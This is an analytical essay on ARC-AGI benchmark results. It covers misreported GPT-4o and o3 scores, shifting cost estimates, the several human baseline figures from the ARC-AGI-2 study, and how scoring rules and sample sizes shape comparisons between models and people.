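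The winning score includes partial credit, which the competition allows. It corresponds to 109.5 of 120 tasks, so Chen's system must have solved only some of the grids in at least one task. Under the stricter official criterion, the system would have scored at most 90.8 percent, still above the 85 percent threshold.

With only 120 tasks, chance also affects the score. The usual 95 percent interval around 91.25 percent runs from about 86 to 96. On another set of similar tasks, Chen's system would probably still have passed 85 percent, but a system that scored 87 percent could easily have fallen short.

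### What the 2026 result shows

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. The system runs an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the model would need about 350 gigabytes of memory, but the contest's four GPUs have 96 in total. To make the model fit, Frieder removed some of its components and stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter. He then trained the compressed model to recover some of the lost quality.

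To solve a task, several copies of the model separately write and test programs that turn the input grids into the output grids. Another step inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. Frieder credits the score to many such design and training choices, none of which accounts for most of it.

A year earlier, the best program within the same limits had solved 24 percent of the private tasks. By late 2026, according to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. Offline systems have also come close to the strongest online ones. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 95.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-2, less than five points above Chen's score, though on a different set of tasks.

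Under the contest's rules, the systems had no internet connection, and the private tasks had never left the offline competition, so the systems can't have looked up the answers or memorized them from training data. They also didn't win by generating the 100 million programs that Chollet's team had imagined in 2024, because a budget of 62,000 tokens per test grid leaves room for a few hundred short programs at most.

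Mitchell's main worry in 2024 was that a large prize gives people a reason to build whatever reaches the target, and that a program could reach it by generating and testing many candidates without forming abstractions as people do. Mitchell compared this to chess, where computers search vast numbers of moves and good human players consider few. The 2026 systems search far less than Greenblatt's approach would have needed to. Frieder's system still writes and tests programs, so its score cannot show whether it finds a rule the way a person does.

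The result is even less informative about how people would do under the same rules, because ARC Prize has published no human scores from contest conditions. The nearest comparison is the 60 percent average for individuals on ARC-AGI-2. Chen's system scored far above that average, but a program that scored 80 percent would also be far above it and would have earned no bonus.

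## Two misreported results on ARC-AGI-1: GPT-4o and o3

Two of the best-known AI results on ARC-AGI-1 were publicly compared with the wrong number. In June 2024, a researcher compared his GPT-4o score on published puzzles with a record set on hidden, harder ones. In December 2024, an article reported that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the average person by scoring 85 percent, which was neither o3's score nor the human average. Readers caught the first mistake, and the researcher corrected it. The article's error was still online in October 2026.

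### GPT-4o and the 34 percent record

A week after ARC Prize announced its 2024 contest, the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris claimed on X that his colleague Ryan Greenblatt had scored 51 percent on the ARC-AGI "test set" with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The previous record was 34 percent. Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Mitchell recalls in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the thread shocked many people who worked on the puzzles. Language models did badly on them without much help, and Chollet had just said in a podcast interview that children could solve them but language models could not.

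Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, described the method. ("SoTA" is short for "state of the art", the best result so far.) He did not ask GPT-4o for the finished grid. He asked it for Python programs that would turn each example input into its output, using a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that presented the grids both as pictures and as text. For each task he then:

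1. collected about 5,000 programs;
2. picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each had actually produced on the examples, and collected about 3,000 corrected versions;
3. ran the programs that got every example right on the test grid, and submitted the three most common answers.

The corrections alone raised the score from 37 to 50 percent. (The 51 percent in the announcement came from an earlier run, before Greenblatt fixed a bug.)

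Greenblatt had tested the method on 100 randomly chosen tasks from the public evaluation set, with three attempts each. The 34 percent record came from the private set, where the contest allowed two attempts. The choice of set affected scores far more than the extra attempt did, since Greenblatt still scored 48 percent with two attempts. A reader of the post pointed out that the system with the 34 percent record had scored 52 percent on the public evaluation tasks. Another reader put that system's scores with three attempts at 54 percent on the public set and 37 percent on the private one.

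On the same set, with the same number of attempts, the previous record holder scored 54 percent and Greenblatt scored 50 percent. Greenblatt's score had a standard error of about five points, so the two results were effectively tied, and his was not a 16-point improvement.

Greenblatt endorsed the first reader's comment and wrote that he "wouldn't have claimed SOTA" if he had known about the older system's public score. Near the top of the post, he linked to the objections. He also changed "this dataset" to "a similarly difficult dataset" in his description of the 34 percent result, but the claim to the record is still in the title.

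The mistake was easy to make because ARC Prize's guide described the public evaluation set and the private set as "intended to be the same difficulty". Greenblatt had assumed that scores on the two sets would be about the same. Even his corrected wording relied on that assumption, which soon turned out to be false.

ARC Prize responded in its *Community Newsletter 1*, eleven days after the contest opened. It welcomed the experiments with GPT-4o but said that only results on the private set counted as official scores. The record on that set had meanwhile risen to 39 percent. Greenblatt's method could not compete for the record because it broke the contest's limits on internet access and running time.

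### The verified scores

To test systems like Greenblatt's on hidden tasks, ARC Prize set up a second leaderboard, with the new semi-private set as a check on public scores. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* contains the first results:

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's method, using GPT-4o | 42 percent | 43 percent |
| Winner of the 2020 competition | 39 percent | 17 percent |
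| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple prompt | 21 percent | 14 percent |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 9 percent | 5 percent |
| Gemini 1.5, simple prompt | 8 percent | 4.5 percent |

The 2020 winner scored 39 percent on the public tasks but less than half that on the hidden ones. Comparing its public score with another system's hidden score would have been the same mistake people made in June 2024. ARC Prize concluded that the public set seemed easier than the private one and listed several possible reasons. One is that many language models have trained on data from GitHub, a code-sharing site where the public tasks and their solutions are freely available.

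Greenblatt's method did as well on the hidden tasks as on the public ones, which is good evidence that it didn't depend on remembered solutions. It also took first place on the new leaderboard. It is unclear whether it was better than the 39 percent system from the contest, because its score of 43 percent came from a different set of 100 tasks, and a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

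The verified public score, 43 percent, was also lower than the original 50 percent. ARC Prize later explained that the verified run used 2,048 programs per task, about a quarter of the original number. Greenblatt had found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three points, so using a quarter as many should lower his two-attempt score by about six points, from 48 to 42. That estimate is close to the verified score partly by luck, because he had measured the three points without the correction step, and his first 100 tasks may have been a little easier or harder than the full set.

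The table also shows why "GPT-4o scored 50 percent" is a poor description of the result. The same model scored 9 percent when ARC Prize simply gave it the public puzzles. Most of the difference came from generating thousands of tries per task and choosing among them.

### How close GPT-4o came to people

Greenblatt was more careful with the human comparison than with the record. He knew that people averaged about 85 percent on the training set (the New York University result was 83.8 percent), and he compared that figure only with his own score of 72 percent on training tasks. He wrote that no human score existed for the harder public evaluation set, and guessed that typical online workers would get about 70 percent on it.

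The *H-ARC* study later that year found that the workers scored 64.2 percent with three attempts, so his guess was six points too high. With two attempts, the workers averaged 60.2 percent, ahead of the 48 percent from his first run and the 42 percent from the verified run.

On the training set, workers averaged 72.6 percent with two attempts across all 400 tasks, and Greenblatt's method using GPT-4o scored 70 percent on a sample of 100. The difference could easily be due to chance. Compared with the 85 percent figure widely quoted at the time, the same score made GPT-4o appear to be 15 points behind people.

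The reader who had objected to the record claim also noticed this problem. ARC Prize was publishing a chart of slow progress toward human level, and the reader complained that such charts compared people's results on the easy training tasks with AI results on the hard ones. Greenblatt agreed with this objection too. I think it was the more important of the two, because anyone could correct the record claim by checking the leaderboard, but almost every later comparison used the same human number.

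### What o3 scored

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released. ARC Prize had tested it on the semi-private and public evaluation sets, at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose. o3 worked through each task six times at the lower level and 1,024 times at the higher level. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked internally.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task at $80 per million tokens |
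|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7 percent | 335,000 | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5 percent | 57 million | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8 percent | 278,000 | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5 percent | 24 million | $1,900 |

Even the lowest of these scores was far above any earlier OpenAI result. The company's previous reasoning model, o1, scored between 25 and 32 percent on the semi-private set, depending on how long it reasoned, according to Willison's live notes on a chart shown in the broadcast.

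Neither 75.7 nor 87.5 percent of 100 tasks is a whole number, so ARC Prize must have given partial credit for tasks with more than one test grid. If every grid in a task had to be right, the scores would be at most 75 and 87 percent. Chance matters more than partial credit. With 100 tasks, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is about 67 to 84 percent for the cheaper run and 81 to 94 percent for the expensive one.

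Even in a run with 1,024 samples, o3 could submit only two answers per test grid. A correct grid among the samples counted only if the system submitted it, so the result is not equivalent to a pooled human score.

### What the runs cost

The cost estimates for o3 changed by a factor of ten while the scores stayed the same. OpenAI had not set a price for the model in December 2024, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by other models' token prices.

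ARC Prize first gave the cost of the cheaper run on the public tasks as $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. It gave no cost for the expensive runs and said only that they took roughly 172 times as much computing. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, a costlier OpenAI model, which was about $600 per million tokens. In December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. At these three prices, the expensive run on the semi-private tasks would cost about $3,400, $34,000 and $4,560 per task, respectively.

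Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, correctly reported the March change as a rise from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task, but also wrote that o3 now had "revised and less impressive results". ARC Prize had changed only the price it assumed, not o3's results.

The price also affects whether the 75.7 percent run met the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. The run cost $2,680 at $80 per million tokens, but would have cost about $20,000 at the March 2025 price. ARC Prize's table still uses the March price in one row, which lists the cheaper public run at $66,772, or $167 per task. At the $80 price used in the other rows, that run would cost $8,880, or $22 per task.

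ARC Prize wrote that it paid people roughly $5 per task. By the current estimate, o3 cost about five times as much as a person in the cheaper setting and about 900 times as much in the more expensive one.

### What "tuned" meant

ARC Prize's chart labelled the model "tuned", and many readers took this to mean that OpenAI had built a special version of o3 for the test. ARC Prize explained that OpenAI had trained the model on 75 percent of the public training set, which is 300 of the 400 easier tasks, and had shared no further details. OpenAI staff said that these tasks were a tiny part of o3's training data and that the company had not tuned the finished model further for ARC-AGI.

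The rules allow developers to train models on the training tasks. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped. This makes it hard to compare o3 fairly with models that had not trained on the tasks. It matters less for the comparison with online workers, who also had some practice before they began.

ARC Prize later described the training less precisely in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), saying that OpenAI had included 75 percent of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that would mean 750 of the 1,000 tasks, at least 350 of them from the evaluation sets, which would have made the test nearly worthless. The earlier description is almost certainly correct.

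### "On par with the average human score"

Four days after the announcement, Bennett and Perrier (2024) wrote in *An AI System Has Reached Human Level on a Test for ‘General Intelligence’* that o3 "scored 85% on the ARC-AGI benchmark", well above the previous best of 55 percent and "on par with the average human score". The article appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

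The first error is the score of 85 percent. None of the four results ARC Prize had published for o3 equals or rounds to that figure. The two official ones, on the semi-private set, were 75.7 and 87.5 percent. Reporting only "85%" also omits that there were two runs and that the higher-scoring one used about 170 times as much computing.

The second error is giving 85 percent as the human average. That figure was the prize threshold, and no study had found such an average on the evaluation tasks. *H-ARC*, which reported a much lower average, had already come out.

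Both errors probably go back to the broadcast. According to the Coconote transcript, Kamradt first gave o3's higher score as 85.7 percent. Someone corrected him, and he restated it as 87.5 percent just before his remark about human performance and the 85 percent threshold. A listener could have taken 85 percent to be the model's score, the human score, or both. Bennett and Perrier may also have meant only that o3 had reached the 85 percent threshold, but that isn't what they wrote.

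Other sources reported o3's score correctly but mistook the 85 percent threshold for a human result. *OpenAI’s Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib, 2024), an article on the legal site Lawfare, gave o3's score as 87.5 percent and added that "human performance is benchmarked at 85 percent". A summary of the broadcast in Video Highlight's *OpenAI o3 and o3-mini* likewise describes o3 as "surpassing human performance benchmarks (85%)".

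The public evaluation set allows the closest comparison between o3 and measured human scores, because o3 and online workers both had two attempts per task on the same 400 tasks. o3 scored 82.8 percent in its cheaper setting, more than 22 points above the workers' average of 60.2 percent.

OpenAI's training data may have included some of the public tasks, which would inflate o3's score on them. But o3 scored 75.7 percent even on the unpublished semi-private tasks, 15 points above the workers' average on the public ones, so it was well ahead of the average online worker rather than on par.

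The best people also scored higher than o3. The two private-set testers scored 97 and 98 percent, about ten points above o3's expensive run. They worked on a different set, but both scores are above the 95 percent interval for o3. By writing that o3 had matched the average person, Bennett and Perrier understated its lead over ordinary workers and did not indicate that skilled people still outscored it.

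Their headline is more defensible than their numbers. o3 did better than most casual participants and worse than two strong ones, which puts it within the human range, so "human level" is a fair, if vague, description. Nobody knows how o3 would have compared with careful adults in general, because no one has given the evaluation set to a group like the supervised recruits in Boston.

Using 85 percent as the human score also makes matching people look more expensive than it was. By that standard, o3 reached human level only in its expensive run, at $4,560 per task, but its cheaper run, at $27 per task, had already beaten the workers' average.

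A smaller problem is that the previous best of 55 percent was the MindsAI team's 55.5 percent on the private set, while o3's official scores came from the semi-private set. The record on that set before o3 was 53.6 percent, according to Chollet and colleagues. The difference is too small to matter, but the same mix-up of sets had embarrassed Greenblatt six months earlier. "Previous best" can also be as ambiguous as "human score". ARC Prize mentioned that a large ensemble of competition programs could reach 81 percent on the private tasks, more than o3's cheaper run scored on the semi-private ones. The 55 percent was the best score of a single system, which is the right comparison for o3.

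Bennett and Perrier also wrote that OpenAI had taken a general version of o3 and "then trained it specifically for the ARC-AGI test". ARC Prize had reported only that the training included 300 public tasks, and OpenAI's staff denied there had been a separate round of training.

The psychology site PsyPost republished the article in January 2025 as *AI reaches human-level performance on general intelligence test*. In October 2026, its copy still included the sentence about 85 percent and had no correction.

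### The o3 that OpenAI released

Bennett and Perrier expected the release of o3 to make it much clearer whether the model was about as adaptable as an average person. OpenAI released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025, but it wasn't the one ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize has since called the earlier model "o3-preview".

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model could take images as input, whereas the preview worked only with text. OpenAI had also adapted the released model for chat and other products, and it had less computing available for each answer. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI tasks, though its training data probably included some of them, since they are public.

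ARC Prize tested the new model on the semi-private set at three levels of reasoning effort. It scored 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium. At high effort, it left so many tasks unanswered that ARC Prize gave it no official score.

The best official score for the released o3 was more than 20 points below that of the preview's cheaper run. The model, its training and the computing power it used had all changed, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which change mattered most. Outsiders could not investigate either, because OpenAI never released the preview.

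*OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, published by The Decoder, correctly reported the lower scores and explained that the preview was a different version. But its headline could make readers think the December measurement was wrong. ARC Prize had measured the preview correctly, and people had wrongly assumed that the released model would be the same.

The preview scored well above the online workers' average of 60.2 percent, but the released o3 scored somewhat below it at medium effort and far below it at low effort. The difference at medium effort is too small to show which did better, because o3's 95 percent interval runs from about 43 to 63 percent and people would probably score less than 60.2 percent on the semi-private tasks. "On par with the average human" would have been a reasonable description of the released o3, but Bennett and Perrier had applied it to the stronger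 preview four months earlier.

### 89 percent of 29 tasks

ARC Prize tested a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, at the same time. It scored 21 percent at low effort and 41 or 42 percent at medium (ARC Prize gives both figures). At high effort, o4-mini returned answers for only 29 of the 100 semi-private tasks and got 89 percent of those right.

At high effort, o4-mini answered only 29 of the 100 tasks and got 89 percent of them right, or about 26. If the 71 missing answers count as wrong, its score is about 26 percent, lower than its score at medium effort. Quoted alone, the 89 percent would put a small, cheap model above the o3 preview's best official score and the prize threshold. Similarly, the released o3 answered only 37 tasks at high effort and got 82 percent of them right, or about 30 percent of the full set.

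The limits follow from the same calculation as for the workers who quit *H-ARC*. With *p* as the share of returned answers that were right and *m* as the share of tasks without an answer, o4-mini's score on the full set could lie anywhere between

(1 − m) × p = 0.29 × 0.89 ≈ 0.26

(1 − m) × p + m ≈ 0.26 + 0.71 = 0.97

This range is 71 points wide, so the test says almost nothing about how o4-mini would have done if it had finished.

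The missing tasks weren't random, either. ARC Prize found that earlier answers were right more often than later ones, and that wrong answers tended to use more tokens. Models at lower effort also tended to fail the tasks that never got an answer. The 29 tasks that did get one were therefore probably among the easiest, so the 89 percent score is a poor guide to the other 71.

ARC Prize published these results for transparency but kept them off its leaderboard. It warned that they were unrepresentative, "should not be reported on", and were at best an upper limit on what the models could do. Any mention of the 89 percent should at least include the 29 tasks.

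The released o3's score at medium effort also depends on how missing answers are counted. ARC Prize counted seven unanswered tasks as wrong, which gave 53 percent. Leaving them out would raise the score to 57 percent, and counting them all as right would raise it to 60 percent, almost exactly the online workers' average.

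## The human study behind ARC-AGI-2 and its five different figures

ARC Prize tested 407 people while building ARC-AGI-2 and has published five human scores from the study: 100, 75, 66, 62 and 60 percent. Some readers have also inferred a sixth from a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper, of about 53 percent or lower, for the semi-private tasks on which ARC Prize ranks commercial models. The figures differ because they measure different things on different sets of tasks. The 60 and 66 percent figures are the closest to an average person's score on the evaluation tasks.

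### The sessions in San Diego

Chollet and colleagues tested people in three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in a conference room in San Diego. Up to 34 people took part at a time, each working alone at a computer. They filled in a short survey, went through a tutorial on the editor and then worked on puzzles in random order. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each solved task. Some people came more than once, so the 407 participants account for 515 sessions.

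The participants had a wide range of jobs and of experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* describes them as non-experts from the general public. None of the background factors in the survey had a clear, statistically significant relationship with performance, and Chollet's team concludes that the tasks measure general problem solving rather than specialist knowledge. The group was still not necessarily representative of the public, because everyone in it had signed up for a paid puzzle session in one city. ARC Prize says about 30 percent of those who registered never came.

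The designers tested 1,417 tasks, which contained 1,848 test pairs. This was deliberately far more than they needed, and only 360 of the tasks went into the three evaluation sets.

Under the scoring rules an "attempt" is a submitted answer, but in the paper's human study it is any look at a task that lasted more than five seconds. For clarity, this section calls such a look a "view". Participants viewed test pairs 13,405 times, about 26 times per session, and solved the pair in 8,277 of those views. The median view lasted 2.3 minutes.

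### What each figure counts

| Figure | What it measures | Tasks it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | Share of tasks that at least two people solved | The evaluation sets, after the designers removed every task that failed this rule |
| 75 percent | Share of people who solved a test pair, averaged over pairs | The final benchmark, probably including easier training tasks |
| 66 percent | Share of tasks the average participant solved | Public evaluation tasks, according to the most specific description |
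| 62 percent | Share of all views that ended in a solution | Every candidate task, including discarded ones |
| 60 percent | "Human panel (average)" | Semi-private tasks, according to a note in the launch post |
| About 53 percent or lower | Solvers per task, divided by an assumed number of testers | Semi-private tasks |

The 62 percent figure is the easiest to check, since 8,277 divided by 13,405 is 0.617. It includes puzzles that the designers later removed as too hard, which lower the figure, and easy ones that they moved to the training set, which raise it. No model has been tested on this same mix of puzzles.

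The study's definitions also affect the 62 percent. Someone who looked at a puzzle for six seconds and moved on counts as a failure, and if the definition is taken literally, someone who came back to a puzzle later counts twice. People could apparently submit more than two answers, since the rule for keeping a task counts only solutions "within their first two attempts". Chollet and colleagues do not say whether the 8,277 solutions include later ones, which would raise the percentage.

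The 75 percent figure is an average over the test pairs in the finished benchmark. That benchmark includes a public training set, where the designers put tasks that most people solved easily. If the average includes those tasks, as the wording suggests, it overstates how well people did on the evaluation sets.

ARC Prize has described the 66 percent figure in three ways. The paper defines it as the share of attempted tasks that the average test-taker solved, but doesn't specify which tasks. The documentation accompanying the puzzle files describes it as average human performance on the public evaluation tasks. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Scientific American that it was the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2. The documentation's description is the most useful because it specifies the set of tasks. Since ARC Prize matched the evaluation sets to within a percentage point,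 an average of 66 percent on the public tasks should mean 65 to 67 percent on the hidden ones.

### Tracing the 60 percent

The 60 percent figure comes from the table in ARC Prize's launch post of 24 March 2025. A note below the table specifies two attempts and the semi-private set. If the note is right, 60 percent is the human average on the same tasks that ARC Prize uses to rank models, which would make it the best baseline available.

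But it doesn't fit well with an average of 66 percent on a public set of the same difficulty. The last round of testing was in May, two months after the post, so the 60 percent may be an early version of the 62 or the 66. ARC Prize has not published the calculation.

The table's human figures for ARC-AGI-1 are another reason for caution about the note. It gives an average of 64.2 percent, which is the three-attempt result from *H-ARC*, although the note promises two attempts. It also gives 98 percent in the row for tasks that at least two people solved. The note places this figure on the public evaluation set, where *H-ARC* found that at least *one* person had solved 97.8 percent of tasks within two attempts, so the label is probably wrong. (One of the first two testers of the private tasks also scored 98 percent, but the share that both of them solved was 95 percent.)

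With two attempts on each test, people average 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 60.2 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which seems to support ARC Prize's claim that the new version has "the same relative ease for humans". The table lists 64.2 percent for ARC-AGI-1 instead of the two-attempt average, so people appear to do slightly worse on ARC-AGI-2.

But equal averages from such different groups are weak evidence for that. The San Diego participants worked in a supervised room and earned $5 for each solved task, while solving another task was worth about 20 cents to the online workers in *H-ARC*. Chollet and colleagues also write that people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly, whereas every ARC-AGI-2 task takes some deliberate thought. The same people would probably score lower on ARC-AGI-2.

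The 60 percent figure has nevertheless become standard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives it as the average human score without mentioning the other averages.

At the launch, ARC Prize promised to release the human results for the public tasks, and a dataset from the study is now on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. Anyone can use such records to check the 66 percent figure. ARC Prize did not promise to release the results for the semi-private tasks, so outsiders may be unable to check the 60 percent figure directly.

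### Is the average really 53 percent?

The lowest estimate uses a chart in the paper showing how many people solved each task. Reading the chart by eye gives an average of about 4.8 solvers per task in the semi-private set. Chollet and colleagues write in a web summary of the paper that about nine or ten people attempted each task. Dividing 4.8 by those numbers gives a success rate of 48 to 53 percent.

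The figure of "9–10 participants" per task is doubtful. It seems to come from dividing the study's 13,405 views of test pairs by its 1,417 tasks, which gives 9.5. But this counts a person twice if they work through a task with two test grids. Dividing by the 1,848 test pairs instead gives 7.25 views per pair. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that between two and ten people attempted each task, so an average of 9.5 would require at least half the tasks to have been attempted by ten people.

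Dividing 4.8 solvers by 7.25 testers gives 66 percent, the published figure for the public set. Using 7.25 testers also comes close to explaining the published 75 percent. The chart shows about 6.4 solvers for the training tasks, or 88 percent, and includes roughly as many training tasks as evaluation tasks, so the overall average would be about 77 percent. With 9.5 testers, it would be about 59 percent.

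These are rough readings of a chart, based on the assumption that each set had the same number of testers per puzzle. Still, the smaller divisor matches one published figure and nearly matches another, while the larger one matches neither. The semi-private set's average is therefore more likely to be in the low or mid 60s than near 53 percent.

### How very hard tasks passed the filter

The designers kept a task for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. A task that most people can't solve may still pass if two of its testers happen to be among the few who can. If a share *p* of people can solve a task and *n* people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

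1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The first subtraction removes the cases in which nobody solves the task, and the second removes those with exactly one solver. If one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.346 − 0.390, or about 26 percent. The table gives this chance for other tasks, with nine testers and with seven.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance of passing with nine testers | Chance of passing with seven testers |
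|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 7 percent | 4 percent |
| 11 percent (one in nine) | 26 percent | 18 percent |
| 20 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 30 percent | 80 percent | 67 percent |
| 50 percent | 98 percent | 94 percent |

So the evaluation sets can include tasks that eight people in nine would fail. The number depends on how many such tasks the designers started with. The chart in the paper shows more than 300 candidates that fewer than two people had solved, so the pool had many hard puzzles. If one person in nine could solve each of 100 candidates, and nine people tested each one, about 26 would have qualified.

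The tasks that pass this way also look easier than they are. Among tasks that one person in nine can solve, those that pass average 2.3 solvers out of nine, more than twice the true rate. For a task that half of all people can solve, the distortion is less than one percentage point. The averages for the evaluation sets are therefore slightly too high as predictions of how new participants would do, by an amount that depends on how many very hard tasks remain.

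*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), a newer benchmark, reports human results without the filter. Its 200 puzzles use the ARC format but are based on real-world things such as melting ice or candles on a cake. Eighty undergraduates submitted one answer per puzzle. On average, 58 percent of their answers were right, and for 93.5 percent of the puzzles, at least two students answered correctly.

Chen's team kept the 13 puzzles that had fewer than two solvers. Dropping them, as ARC Prize did, would have raised the share of puzzles with at least two solvers from 93.5 to 100 percent. It would also have raised the average to about 62 percent, because nearly all the answers to those 13 were wrong.

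One of the 13 puzzles is based on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, and only one of six students solved it. Chen and colleagues point out that whether such a puzzle passes can depend on who is given it. Six people who had forgotten their school physics would have to rediscover the law, or at least notice that the coloured area stays the same size.

### Tasks with several grids or several readings

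About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test pair. Chollet's team kept such a task only if two people each solved "one or more sub-pairs", meaning at least one of its test grids. A task could therefore count as solved by two people who had each solved a different grid, even if nobody had solved all of them. The official criterion requires every grid to be solved, so the human score for that task would be zero.

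This may never have happened in the evaluation sets. Chollet and colleagues describe a final check in which "two independent human testers completed every task" in those sets. If "completed" means they got every grid right, the 100 percent figure also meets the stricter standard. But the sentence refers to the chart of solvers per puzzle, so it may only restate the earlier rule.

Partial success affects the averages less. The 62 and 75 percent figures count each test pair separately. If people solved 75 percent of pairs, and solving one pair in a task made them no more likely to solve the next, they would fully solve about 69 percent of tasks, given the study's mix of tasks. The real drop must be smaller, because someone who has found the rule for one pair will usually apply it correctly to the other.

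AI systems can get partial credit as well. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that its developer submitted to ARC Prize, and reports accuracy with half a point for solving one of two grids. Such scores can reasonably be compared with a human average over test pairs. Comparing them with the share of tasks that people solved completely would slightly disadvantage people.

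The deliberately ambiguous tasks are harder to adjust for. If a puzzle has two equally good interpretations, a solver who notices both can submit both and is certain to succeed, while a solver who notices only one has a 50 percent chance. With three equally good interpretations, even a perfect solver would have only a two-in-three chance.

Some human failures may therefore be bad luck, and ARC Prize hasn't published how many tasks are ambiguous. The two-solver rule removes puzzles whose intended answer almost nobody finds, but it is much less effective at removing puzzles with several defensible answers. If a third of people find the intended answer to such a puzzle, it still has an 86 percent chance of passing with nine testers.

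### Did people skip the hard puzzles?

The way ARC Prize paid participants gave them a reason to give up early on hard puzzles. A participant solved about 16 test pairs in an average session, so the bonuses came to at most $80, or about 90 cents a minute. At that rate, anyone who expected to need more than about six minutes for a puzzle would earn more by moving on. People would have had less reason to leave the hard puzzles if they had been given a fixed set and no time limit.

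The timing data suggest that people did not just glance at puzzles and skip them. The median time was 2.3 minutes for all views and 2.2 minutes for solved puzzles. Because the overall median is higher, at least half of the unsuccessful views must have lasted about 2.3 minutes or more. Chollet and colleagues observed that most participants took the puzzles in order, as instructed, and only occasionally went back to one they had failed.

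The data are consistent with participants often giving up on a puzzle after three or four minutes. The averages measure what people solve when they spend a few minutes on each puzzle and have other puzzles waiting. They would surely solve more with an hour for a single puzzle, but the study had no untimed group, so nobody can tell how much more.

Haste can also cause slips in drawing. Kamradt mentioned that the grids in ARC-AGI-2 are larger and that people have to be more precise. In the *ARCANA* study, 10.6 percent of the answers showed the right idea but had one or two wrong cells, and counting these as correct would raise the average from 58 to 69 percent. One researcher judged all the answers alone, and the students had no second attempt to fix mistakes, so the loss from slips on ARC-AGI-2 is probably smaller. It could still be several points, more than the evidence from ARC-AGI-1 suggests.

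### The dispute over the 100 percent

ARC Prize's leaderboard puts the human panel at 100 percent. The organisers justify this figure by the purpose of the test. They want puzzles that people can solve and AI cannot, and they have proposed that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can find such puzzles any more. They therefore need to know that people can solve each puzzle, because a model's failure on an impossible one would mean nothing. *ARC Prize 2025* states that people with no prior training can solve every task.

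The study supports this well, at least for the three evaluation sets. The paper extends the claim to all of ARC-AGI-2, but it also says that the designers did not fully test every training task on people. The study does not show that the tasks are easy, since a puzzle could pass if two of its nine testers solved it.

Critics object that the 100 percent figure is ranked alongside the scores of individual models, although no single person is known to have achieved it. The study was not designed to find such a person. The average participant viewed 33 test pairs, of which perhaps eight were in the evaluation sets, since only about a quarter of the candidate tasks went into those sets. The sentence about two testers who "completed every task" probably doesn't mean that the same two people solved all 360, because ARC Prize has never mentioned a perfect individual score.

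Kamradt told Scientific American that the combined answers of five to ten people will contain the right answer to every question. That is true of the original testers, because the designers removed the questions for which it was false, but it probably isn't true of a new group. If just ten of the 120 tasks in a set were so hard that only one person in five could solve each, ten new people would have about a one-in-three chance of solving all ten tasks between them.

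The cost next to the panel's score has the same problem. ARC Prize's launch table gives $17 per task for both the average person and the panel. That is about right for an individual, whose earnings work out at roughly $14 to $17 per solved task, given the pay and the number of puzzles people solved. But the panel's result required paying everyone who tried each puzzle, including those who failed, which comes to something like $65 to $85 per candidate task over the whole study.

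The label "human panel" has misled at least one news outlet. The Decoder reported that average test-takers reached 60 percent while "a panel of 10 experts reached 100 percent", at about $17 per task. The testers weren't experts, and no group of ten took the test together. The mistake is understandable, because a panel usually means a group that works together. A label such as "tasks solved by at least two testers" would make the organisers' point and be much harder to misread.

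## Reports that models passed the human score on ARC-AGI-2

AI systems passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2 between November 2025 and February 2026. The date depends on which human average is used and whether scores on published puzzles count. ARC Prize's results page now lists 95.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, more than 20 points above the highest average from the San Diego study. No model can beat the "human panel" score, because it is 100 percent, the maximum possible.

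### From 3 to 54 percent

In spring 2025, people usually compared o3's score of 3 percent with the average person's 60 percent. ARC Prize had tested o3 on the semi-private set at medium reasoning effort. Chollet and colleagues generally don't treat scores below 5 percent as meaningful, because a few lucky pattern matches can produce them, so o3 effectively scored zero. It was 50 points behind even the lowest human estimate, 53 percent, so the choice of human figure made no difference to this comparison.

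In November 2025, the startup Poetiq announced that its system had scored 61 percent on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. The system has language models write code for each puzzle, runs the code, corrects errors and combines the results of several independent runs. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that the system had beaten the human average of 60 percent.

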